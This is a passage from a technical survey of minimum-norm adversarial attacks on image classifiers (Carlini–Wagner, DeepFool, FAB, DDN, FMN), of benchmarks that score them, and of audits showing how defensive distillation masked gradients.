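$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

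The loss is the amount by which the target class's logit falls below the highest logit of any other class. With κ = 0, the loss is zero once the target class has the highest logit, and the optimiser then only shrinks the perturbation. With a larger κ, the target class's logit must exceed every other by at least κ, so the model misclassifies the input with more confidence.

Here $c$ multiplies the loss, so the attacker wants the smallest value that succeeds. In the curved example, the untargeted version minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2+c\max(f,0)$. For small $c$, the minimum is at

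$$\delta=\Big(\frac{c}{1-c},\;c\Big).$$

With $c=0.25$ the minimum is at (0.333, 0.25), and the margin is still 1.72. At $c=0.435$ the minimum reaches the boundary, exactly at the shortest perturbation. A larger $c$ does not move the minimum but makes it harder to find, because the first steps follow almost only the gradient of the loss, which leads toward the point at 0.913. A binary search between 0 and 1 tries 0.5, which succeeds, then 0.25 and 0.375, which fail, then 0.4375, which succeeds, converging on 0.435.

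No single $c$ suits every image. For a linear margin $m$ with gradient $w$, the required value is $2m/\|w\|_2^2$, so a gradient one tenth as long needs a constant one hundred times as large. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best constant ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ between images, and that adversarially trained models often needed higher values. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they used 20 rounds of binary search for $c$ and ran 10,000 gradient steps in each round, or 200,000 steps per adversarial example. They took these steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable.

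Carlini and Wagner chose the logit loss after testing seven candidates on MNIST. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit loss and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the average L2 length of the perturbation was 3.47 with the logit loss and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Three losses built on probabilities instead of logits succeeded on only 44% to 55% of attempts.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, so the target's probability $p_t$ follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. With a loss of $0.5-p_t$, the optimiser needs a very large $c$ to start moving, but the same $c$ is far too large once the curve steepens. When they allowed constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average chosen for this loss was $10^6$.

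They say that a similar argument applies to cross-entropy, but that depends on whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack raises $-\log p_y$, whose gradient is tiny while the model is confident in the true class $y$. A targeted attack lowers $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the target class. For two classes, the gradient of this loss is proportional to $1-p_t$, which is close to 1 at the start. This may be why cross-entropy always succeeded in their targeted tests while $0.5-p_t$ often failed.

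To keep pixel values legal, the attack optimises a new variable $w$ and sets

$$x+\delta=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big).$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 for any value of $w$. Clipping after each step would disturb optimisers such as Adam that carry information from earlier steps. Clipping inside the loss creates flat spots, where a value that has moved past the limit has zero gradient and the optimiser gets no signal to move it back.

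Carlini and Wagner also start from several random points near the image, to reduce the risk of ending in a poor local minimum. Their perturbations are so small that rounding to whole brightness levels can undo them, so when needed they repair the rounded image by changing one value at a time. For the L0 norm, the number of changed pixels, they run the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run they hold the pixels that matter least unchanged, until the remaining ones can no longer cause an error.

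### DeepFool: projecting onto a linearised boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoid the constant $c$ by pretending that the network is linear. For a linear model the shortest perturbation has an exact formula, so DeepFool applies that formula, moves, and repeats the calculation at the new point:

$$\text{step}=-\frac{m}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g .$$

Here $m$ and $g$ are the margin and its gradient at the current point, so the gradient sets both the direction and the length of the step. With several classes, DeepFool linearises the boundary with each rival class and moves to the nearest linearised boundary. It stops at the first misclassified point. The steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. For L∞ perturbations the step becomes $-m/\|g\|_1$ times the signs of the gradient, in line with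 the dual-norm rule.

For two classes, DeepFool is a version of Newton's method, which finds where a function is zero by following its tangent. It needs no step size. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists three other settings: the number of classes to test, a criterion that prevents vanishing updates, and a cap on iterations. The number of classes matters on ImageNet, where testing all 999 rival classes would require a separate gradient for each. The original attack cannot target a specific class.

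In the curved example, the first step is 3/8 of (2, 2), or (0.75, 0.75), with a length of 1.06. The margin there is −0.56, so DeepFool stops well beyond the boundary. The step is too long because the linear estimate doesn't account for the margin falling faster as $x_1$ grows. The perturbation is 20% longer than the shortest one. Most of the excess is overshoot, since moving back to the boundary along the same line would reduce the length to 0.913.

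If the margin had flattened out instead, the first step would have stopped short of the decision boundary. DeepFool would then have taken the shortest route from the new point, although the attacker wants the shortest route from the original image. Later steps don't correct for this difference. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and don't claim that it finds the smallest perturbation.

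In 2015, DeepFool was much faster than L-BFGS. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while L-BFGS took more than 50, and the perturbations were about the same size. This made DeepFool a popular way to estimate the distance to the boundary. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used it to track that distance and found that the boundary moved closer to the images as ordinary training went on. Where DeepFool failed, they added random noise to the image and tried again. They treat the results as upper bounds on the distance.

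An upper bound can mislead if its error changes from one network to another. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Max-pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with their own attack. DeepFool therefore exaggerated the gain in robustness, and a trend measured during training could be misleading for the same reason.

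### SuperDeepFool: correcting the direction

SuperDeepFool, the attack that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues developed, adds a correction for direction. After DeepFool has found a misclassified point $\tilde x$, SuperDeepFool computes the margin's gradient $w$ there and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it:

$$x=x_0+\frac{(\tilde x-x_0)\cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$

The shortest perturbation is parallel to the gradient at its end point, so this projection would leave it unchanged. If the projected point is classified correctly, DeepFool starts again from there. Otherwise, the loop ends and a line search shortens the perturbation, keeping its direction, until its end point reaches the boundary.

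In the curved example, DeepFool stops at (1.75, 0.75), where the gradient is (−3.5, −2). Projecting the perturbation (0.75, 0.75) onto that direction gives (0.888, 0.508), which has length 1.023. The resulting point is still misclassified, and the line search shortens the perturbation to length 0.884. This one correction reduces the error in direction from 15.5 degrees to about 0.3, because the gradient at the overshot point points in almost the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point.

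Each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of the angle it corrects. This can move the point back across the boundary, so several projections in a row can undo DeepFool's progress. On CIFAR-10, one DeepFool step followed by three projections gave a median perturbation length of 0.14, compared with 0.15 for DeepFool alone. Running DeepFool until the model misclassified the point before each single projection gave 0.10, using 32 gradient evaluations instead of 14.

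Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked the angles on three CIFAR-10 networks. They report the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which should be 1 for a shortest perturbation ending on a smooth boundary:

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early convolutional network | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer residual network | 0.21 | 0.80 |

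On ResNet-18, DeepFool's cosine corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees from the normal to the local boundary, so its perturbations run almost parallel to the boundary. SuperDeepFool's corresponds to 44 degrees, which is a large improvement. But the shortest perturbation should meet the boundary at a right angle, so either many of SuperDeepFool's perturbations aren't the shortest or the gradient still turns sharply around their end points.

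Overshoot explains only part of DeepFool's error. On the WRN-28-10 network, a final line search shortened DeepFool's perturbations from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool's perturbations were 0.10 without a line search and 0.09 with one.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, also linearises the nearest boundary at the current point, but keeps pulling the search towards the original image. Each iteration computes two projections onto the linearised boundary, one from the current point and one from the original image. The next point is a weighted average of the two. The weight on the original's projection is

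$$\alpha=\min\Big\{\frac{d_{\text{current}}}{d_{\text{current}}+d_{\text{original}}},\ \alpha_{\max}\Big\},$$

where the two distances run from each point to the linearised boundary. When the current point is already close to the boundary, α is small and the attack stays nearby, where the linear approximation is most reliable.

DeepFool ignores the pixel limits when it projects, and implementations clip the result afterwards, which can move it off the linearised boundary. FAB finds the closest point on the linearised boundary that is also within the pixel limits, which takes about as much computation as sorting the pixel values. If no point on that boundary is within the limits, FAB moves to the allowed image closest to the boundary. It then extrapolates slightly to help the image cross the true boundary.

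Each time FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues. This lets it follow the decision boundary towards closer points instead of stopping at the first misclassification. When the iterations run out, it uses three forward passes to search along the line between the original and the closest adversarial example it has found.

For the curved example, we leave out FAB's extrapolation and cap α at 0.1. The first step is the same as DeepFool's and has a length of 1.061. Moving back by 10% leaves the point slightly beyond the boundary, and the next iteration shortens the perturbation to 0.913 without changing its direction. The next backward step lands on the correct side, and the pull towards the original's projection starts to turn the perturbation. The perturbations for the next two adversarial points have lengths of 0.907 and 0.901.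 FAB is slower than SuperDeepFool here because its small α allows only a slight turn in each iteration.

FAB has no step size. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change its result, because the gap between logits and the gradient of that gap scale by the same factor. PGD on the cross-entropy loss lacks this property, because scaling up the logits of a correctly classified image can make the gradient of the loss vanish.

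### Decoupled Direction and Norm

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), the attack by Rony and colleagues, returns to ordinary gradient steps but removes the penalty. It turns the minimum-norm problem into a sequence of fixed-budget problems and adjusts the budget after each step. The attack starts with a norm of ε = 1 and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point and scale it to a fixed length.
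2. Add it to the perturbation.
3. Multiply ε by $1-\gamma$ if the current point is misclassified, and by $1+\gamma$ if it isn't.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixel values.

The gradient controls only the direction, and a yes-or-no test controls the length. Scaling the gradient to a fixed length also deals with the main weakness of cross-entropy, whose gradient can grow by several orders of magnitude during an attack.

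In the curved example, with γ = 0.05 and gradient steps of length 0.5, the first five perturbations have norms 1.05, 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. The first four cause errors but the fifth doesn't, so the attack increases the norm to 0.898, and the sixth perturbation causes an error. Meanwhile, the gradient steps have turned the perturbation from 45 degrees to 32 degrees above the horizontal axis, close to the ideal 29.5. From then on, the norm alternately decreases and increases as the perturbation crosses the boundary. Each pair of iterations multiplies the norm by $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma)=1-\gamma^2$, which reduces it by 0.25%.

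With a fixed γ, DDN is slow when its starting norm is far from the distance to the nearest error. If that distance is 0.1, DDN needs 45 reductions of 5% to reach it from a norm of 1. DDN was still much faster than a search over penalties. In 2018, Rony and colleagues reported attacking 1,000 ImageNet images with it in under ten minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours. That speed made it practical to generate DDN examples during training.

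### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues extended the same idea to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). Their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) uses the margin as its loss, which gives both a direction and an estimate of the distance. In the untargeted version below, $q$ is the dual of the norm $p$, and `best` is the shortest successful perturbation so far.

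```
delta = 0;  eps = 0;  best = none
for k = 1 to K:
    m = margin(x + delta)
    g = gradient of the margin at x + delta
    gamma, alpha = step sizes for iteration k

    # Adjust the norm limit
    if m >= 0 and best is none:
        eps = norm_p(delta) + m / norm_q(g)
    else if m >= 0:
        eps = eps * (1 + gamma)
    else:
        if best is none or norm_p(delta) <= norm_p(best):
            best = delta
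        eps = min(eps * (1 - gamma), norm_p(best))

    # Adjust the perturbation
    delta = delta - alpha * g / norm_2(g)
    delta = project(delta, L_p ball of radius eps)
    delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x

return x + best
```

Until FMN finds a perturbation that causes an error, it uses DeepFool's linear estimate to set the limit ε to the current perturbation's length plus the ratio of the margin to the dual norm of the gradient. It therefore needs no starting guess for ε. After the first error, it raises or lowers ε by a factor, as DDN does, but caps each reduced limit at the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far.

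Both step sizes shrink over the run. For γ, the schedule is

$$\gamma_k=\gamma_K+\tfrac12(\gamma_0-\gamma_K)\Big(1+\cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\Big),$$

which starts near $\gamma_0$ and ends at $\gamma_K$. The early iterations make large corrections, and the late ones make small adjustments around the boundary.

DDN always rescales the perturbation to length ε, but FMN shortens it only if it is longer than ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling stops an attack from exploring its surroundings under norms that favour changing few pixels. For L∞ and L2, FMN projects as PGD does. For L0 it keeps only the ε largest changes, and for L1 it uses a separate algorithm. The gradient step is the same for every norm because FMN keeps the gradient's direction instead of taking its signs.

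In the curved example, suppose γ stays at 0.05 and the gradient step at 0.5. The first limit is 1.06, but the first step is only 0.5 long and the prediction stays correct. FMN then estimates the remaining distance at 0.434 and sets the limit to 0.934, where it finds an error. The next perturbation, with length 0.887, fails, but the two after it, with lengths 0.932 and 0.885, succeed. After five updates, the best perturbation is within 0.2% of the length of the shortest one that causes an error. This accuracy is partly luck, because the last limit fell just above the true distance.

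An attacker can also start FMN from an image that the model already assigns to another class. Ten steps of binary search between that image and the original find a point near the boundary, and FMN then runs its usual iterations from that point.

### Costs and typical failures

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted gradient evaluations per image on an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 network for CIFAR-10. DeepFool and SuperDeepFool stop by themselves, so their counts are averages. The count of 100 for FAB, DDN and FMN matches an iteration budget the experimenters set. That count may be too low for FAB, since the same paper counts 10,000 evaluations for 1,000 FAB iterations on MNIST, which has ten classes.

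A fixed budget can also be too small. On a robust MNIST model, FMN succeeded on 89% of images with 1,000 iterations and on 67.8% with 100. A large budget doesn't guarantee success. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 90,000 evaluations per image on the same model and succeeded on 4.63%.

| Attack | Norms | Gradient evaluations | Length in the curved example (shortest: 0.884) | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
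| L-BFGS | L2 | One full optimisation per value of $c$ | 0.884 with the right $c$ | A badly chosen $c$ gives no error or an overlong perturbation |
| Carlini–Wagner | L0, L2, L∞ | 90,000 | 0.884 with the right $c$ | Very slow; a large $c$ makes the first steps greedy |
| DeepFool | L2, L∞, other Lp | 14 | 1.061 | Overshoots and meets the boundary at a slant |
| SuperDeepFool | L2, with an L∞ variant | 25 | 1.023, or 0.884 after a line search | Can stop before the direction is fully corrected |
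| FAB | L1, L2, L∞ | 100 | 0.901 after four iterations | Turns slowly towards the shortest direction |
| DDN | L2 | 100 | 0.898 after six iterations | Runs out of iterations if the starting norm is far off |
| FMN | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | 100 | 0.885 after five iterations | Misses errors on robust models when iterations are few |

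## Measured tests of how close attacks come to the smallest perturbation

In the curved example, a short calculation gives the smallest perturbation, which shows how far each attack overshoots. A formal verifier can find the smallest perturbation for a neural network by proving that no smaller one works, but only if the network is very small. For larger networks, researchers compare each attack's perturbation with the smallest one found by any attack in a large pool.

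### Exact minima on a small network

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the perturbations found by Carlini and Wagner's attack with the smallest possible ones on an MNIST classifier. The classifier had three fully connected layers, about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and was 97% accurate.

The verifier Reluplex translates a ReLU network into linear equations and one extra constraint for each ReLU unit. For a given image, target class and distance, it either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. If the attack has found a perturbation of size 0.04, Reluplex first checks 0.02. If it proves that no adversarial example exists within 0.02, it checks 0.03. The search ends when the largest distance proved safe and the smallest distance at which an adversarial example has been found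 are less than 0.001 apart.

Carlini and colleagues attacked each of ten test digits towards all nine wrong classes, which gave 90 problems for each network and norm. They repeated this on a copy of the network trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Reluplex timed out on many problems, especially for L1, which needs an extra constraint for each of the 784 pixels.

| Network and norm | Problems solved exactly, of 90 | Attack's mean distance | True mean minimum | Mean improvement per problem |
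|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the row with only six solved problems, the attack usually came close to the true minimum. But in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the iterative attack's best result. The large gaps were also concentrated in particular images. On the adversarially trained network, the true L∞ minima for an image of the digit 9 were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's results.

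Gradient descent had missed the smallest perturbation because it settled in a local minimum. In the most extreme cases, it had first moved away from the nearest error for most target classes. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting image a small step towards the true minimum, descent converged to it. Small random steps didn't help much because they seldom provided a better starting point.

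These distances are accurate to within 0.001, which no test on a large network can match. However, they come from ten images and a tiny network, and Reluplex tended to solve the easier problems. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean L∞ distance was 0.042 for the solved problems and 0.063 for all 90. The gap between the attack's distance and the smallest possible one could be larger on the unsolved problems.

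Exact minima also allow a defence to be judged without relying on any attack. Reluplex solved 35 of the L∞ problems on both networks, and adversarial training raised the mean minimum perturbation for these from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Gradient masking can't explain this gain, because Reluplex doesn't follow gradients. However, the minimum fell in 7 of the 35 problems, by 12.8% on average.

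### AttackBench: scoring attacks against the best known result

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks on networks that are too large for a verifier. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models, with default settings. (They give the total as 815 experiments, but the runs they itemise add up to 650.)

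AttackBench counts the forward and backward passes through each model and stops an attack after a total of 2,000 per image. An attack that needs one of each per step can therefore take 1,000 steps. AttackBench keeps the shortest successful perturbation from the whole run, whereas many implementations return only the last one. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, it searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

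The score, called optimality, compares two curves of robust accuracy against ε. One comes from the attack, and the other from the shortest perturbation that any attack found for each image. If $A$ is the area under a curve, then

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}},$$

where ρ is the model's clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the best results reduce robust accuracy to zero. When clean accuracy is 100%, the area is simply the mean distance, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$.

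Suppose two attacks find these distances, in brightness levels, for four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean, capped at 12 | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 7.25 | 4.75/5 = 95% |
| Attack B | 3 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5/5 = 90% |
| Best of both | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 100% |

If a third attack needs only 1 level for the first image and matches the best result on the others, the best mean falls to 6.75. A's score then drops to 90% and B's to 86%, although neither attack has changed. A score of 95% therefore doesn't mean an attack is within 5% of the true minimum. If every attack in the pool follows the gradient into the same local minimum, the score can't be used to detect this.

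Cinà and colleagues average the score over the models for each dataset. The leading attacks were:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, both 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, and its targeted form tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the perturbation and the penalty weight together, and σ-zero is a specialised L0 attack. APGD does strikingly well for an attack that Croce and Hein designed for a fixed perturbation budget.

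DeepFool did badly. Its better L2 version scored 40.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 37.9% for a single gradient step with a search over step length. DeepFool used about 500 of its 2,000 passes because it stops at the first misclassified point and can't use the rest to find a smaller perturbation.

Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size, and none of the top-ranked ones keeps its step size fixed. These are complete attacks that also differ in other ways, so the pattern doesn't show how much each feature contributes.

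Some of the largest differences were between versions of the same attack. For L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with the original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART's default of five random starts, instead of one, used up the passes before the search had tried small values of ε. On ImageNet with the L∞ norm, APGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% with the original code. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib used a rescaled margin as its loss, while the original code used cross-entropy. The two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10, so the effect must depend on the model or dataset.

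They also found outright coding errors. For example, the TorchAttacks version of DeepFool crashed on some class labels, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashed during projection. The EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and in a follow-up with no new experiments, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that flawed attack code could make a robustness certificate invalid.

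### Tuning one attack to each model

Default settings may also understate an attack's strength. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, made the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule of the FMN attack interchangeable, giving 12 combinations. For each one, they tuned settings such as the initial step size and momentum. After eight initial trials, they chose each of the next 24 using a statistical model that predicted the median perturbation size for untried settings. They tuned and tested on separate images, using only the L∞ norm.

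At the usual budgets, the tuned FMN attack found lower robust accuracy than APGD on seven of nine robust CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. Changing the loss gave the most consistent improvement. FMN originally used the margin as its loss, but most of the best combinations divided the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The combination of this loss, gradient descent and FMN's original cosine schedule ranked in the top three for every CIFAR-10 model and first for six.

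Mura and colleagues argue that the division helps because it makes the loss insensitive to the scale of the logits, which makes the step size easier to tune. That can't be the whole reason, because their L∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient and so already ignores its scale. The division also changes the gradient's direction, which may matter more. The choice of optimiser seems less important once its settings are right. On the first CIFAR-10 model, gradient descent and AdaMax, a variant of Adam, gave median perturbations of 0.0481 and 0.0482.

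Tuning one combination took 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack on the same 128 images, so tuning all 12 combinations would take about 53 minutes per model. The tuned attack then computed a curve of robust accuracy in about 5 seconds, while APGD needed about 20 seconds and repeated runs. The results show that FMN missed shorter perturbations with its default settings, but not that it is a better algorithm than APGD, which received no comparable tuning.

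### Attack ensembles and AutoAttack

No single attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so different attacks must do best on different images. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles that run several minimum-norm attacks, including PDPGD, FMN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD, and keep the shortest perturbation for each image. Their program started with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gave more queries (forward or backward passes) to whichever attack would raise average optimality most per extra query. They built the ensembles using 17 defences, saved them at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and tested them on 13 defences not used in the selection.

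The table shows the number of held-out defences on which an ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The first comparison uses optimality over the whole curve, and the second uses robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε.

| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Usual ε: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Mean robust accuracy at usual ε with 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 / 12 / 13 | 2 / 7 / 10 | 0.6 points below AutoAttack's |
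| L2 | 12 / 12 / 12 | 13 / 13 / 13 | 1.5 points below |
| L∞ | 9 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 5 | 0.2 points above |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the ensembles are clearly stronger than AutoAttack for L2. For L∞, the norm that most published defences target, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the usual ε. It also uses fewer queries there, averaging at most 6,691 per image on any held-out defence, because it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds. However, those queries test only one ε.

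The whole-curve comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the best known distances come from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and that pool doesn't include AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by running the attack at ten values of ε and drawing straight lines between the results. They acknowledge that their pool can't fairly test defences that hide or break the gradient, because it contains only gradient-based attacks.

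More queries improved the L∞ results only slightly. The largest ensemble used 8,700 of its 12,000 queries for random restarts, yet mean optimality on the held-out defences rose only from 99.29% at 4,000 queries to 99.57% at 12,000. Either the attacks are already near the true minimum or, as on the small MNIST network, random restarts rarely find a smaller perturbation. Optimality can't be used to distinguish these cases because it is scored against the same pool of attacks.

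Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at different values of ε. For L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places, and for L∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 defence had a robust accuracy of 71.1% and another 58.9%, but the second had the higher accuracy at larger budgets. Some changes of rank mean less, because several defences are within a percentage point of each other, or ten images in a test of 1,000. For L∞, they found only one pair that changed order above the usual ε, so most of the L∞ reordering probably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

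One proposal is to rank defences by the area under the whole curve, which removes the choice of ε but not the choice of norm. The CIFAR-10 defence that came first for L∞ was 13th for L0, 14th for L1 and 16th for L2.

### How freely an L1 attack can spread its changes

For a linear model, the smallest L1 perturbation puts the whole change into one pixel value until that value reaches its legal limit. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much real attacks depend on such large changes to single values by keeping the L1 budget fixed and capping the change to any one value.

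With an L1 budget of 4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an attacker can change four values by the full range. If each change is capped at 16/255, the attacker must change at least 64 values to use the whole budget. On a linear model, the effect of a perturbation then depends on the average of the 64 largest weights instead of the four largest. The cap weakens the attack only slightly if the two averages are similar.

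Shirian and colleagues ran APGD, FMN and SLIDE (an L1 version of PGD that changes only the values with the largest gradients) on six ordinarily trained models. For each of the 18 attack-model pairs, they looked for the tightest cap on the change to any single value that preserved at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate. All 18 caps were between 2/255 and 32/255, and the median share of success kept was 97%. That median is high partly because the selection rule excluded caps that kept less than 95%, so the tightness of the caps is more informative. Across the pairs, the largest change to a single value typically fell by 80%.

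The cap spread the perturbations over more values as well as limiting their largest change. For each successful capped perturbation, Shirian and colleagues ran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same total L1 change. With APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the uncapped attack succeeded 97% of the time. Its median largest change was 0.457, compared with 0.016 under the cap. The effective number of changed values, $\|\delta\|_1^2/\|\delta\|_2^2$, was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it.

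These medians imply that the two perturbations point in quite different directions. Their dot product can't exceed the largest capped change times the L1 norm of the uncapped perturbation. If both use the full budget of 20, their cosine is at most about 0.48, so they are at least 61 degrees apart. An attacker can therefore often cause an error on the same image with at least two very different perturbations. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that many orthogonal directions succeed, although the capped study didn't measure how many such perturbations exist.

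The spread-out perturbations still depended on the gradient. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished APGD perturbations to 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, only 46.7% still caused errors, compared with about 92% when they enforced the cap at every step. Clipping finished FMN perturbations left a success rate of 3.8%, while enforcing the cap during the search again gave about 92%. Clipping probably reduces FMN's success more because FMN stops just beyond the decision boundary, where losing a small part of the perturbation is enough to restore the correct prediction. An attack that meets the cap during the search can use the gradient to choose other pixels to change.

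The cap sometimes increased the success rate. On a vision transformer, APGD fooled the model on 63.5% of ImageNet images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some perturbations that would have fooled the model. In a separate test of 700 images on the ResNet-50, using five random starts reduced uncapped APGD's deficit relative to a cap of 64/255 from 4 percentage points to 2. Because the uncapped search can miss successful perturbations, its success rate is an imperfect baseline for the 97% figure. The baseline runs also used each attack's original projection code, while the capped runs used new code.

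Capping the change to each pixel weakened attacks more on adversarially trained models. On two models trained against L∞ perturbations, every cap tested reduced APGD's success by more than 5%. On one of these models, a cap of 4/255 did not reduce SLIDE's success by that much, but even without a cap SLIDE fooled the model on only 6% of images, compared with 21% for APGD. Training against small changes to every pixel may have left these models most vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels.

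## Audits of defences: what happens when the gradient misleads

The attacks in the previous section sometimes missed a shorter perturbation, but they usually found some error. On other models, gradient attacks fail on most images. Either such a model is more robust, or its gradient no longer leads to nearby errors that still exist, which is called gradient masking. Researchers can distinguish the two by correcting the gradient that the attack follows, without changing the model. If the attack then succeeds within the same perturbation budget, the model already had those errors before the correction.

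### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training in two stages. During training, the first network divides its logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output probabilities at the same temperature, but classifies images at a temperature of 1. On one network, an attack that alters a few pixels succeeded 95% of the time without this defence and under 0.5% of the time with it. The gradients the attack relied on shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$.

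The temperature explains the tiny gradients. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST, where the average sum of absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482. At a temperature of 1, the logits are no longer divided by 100, so the softmax saturates. It gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and its gradient is close to zero.

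If distillation turns the cat picture's logits from 3, 1 and 0 into 300, 100 and 0, the weight of "dog" in the cross-entropy gradient, which is that class's probability, falls to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so the computed gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't change the image. The gradient of the margin isn't multiplied by such a weight. It is 100 times longer than before and points in the same direction, so Carlini and Wagner's logit loss still works.

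Dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is the highest. The distilled network therefore makes the same prediction for every image at either temperature and has the same adversarial examples, even though the loss gradient differs.

When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ and simplified the rule for choosing pixels, the few-pixel attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, compared with 0.45% for the original. The attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported in the same month that the defence also stopped FGSM, which is what would happen if the gradient had vanished.

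In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) changed an attack to use the model's logits instead of its softmax output, and robust accuracy on MNIST fell from 95% to 1%. Their L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square, so true robust accuracy can't be much above 10%, and the attack that gave the original 95% must have failed.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradient. They made adversarial examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence, and the distilled network misclassified them too. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

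### The ICLR 2018 audit

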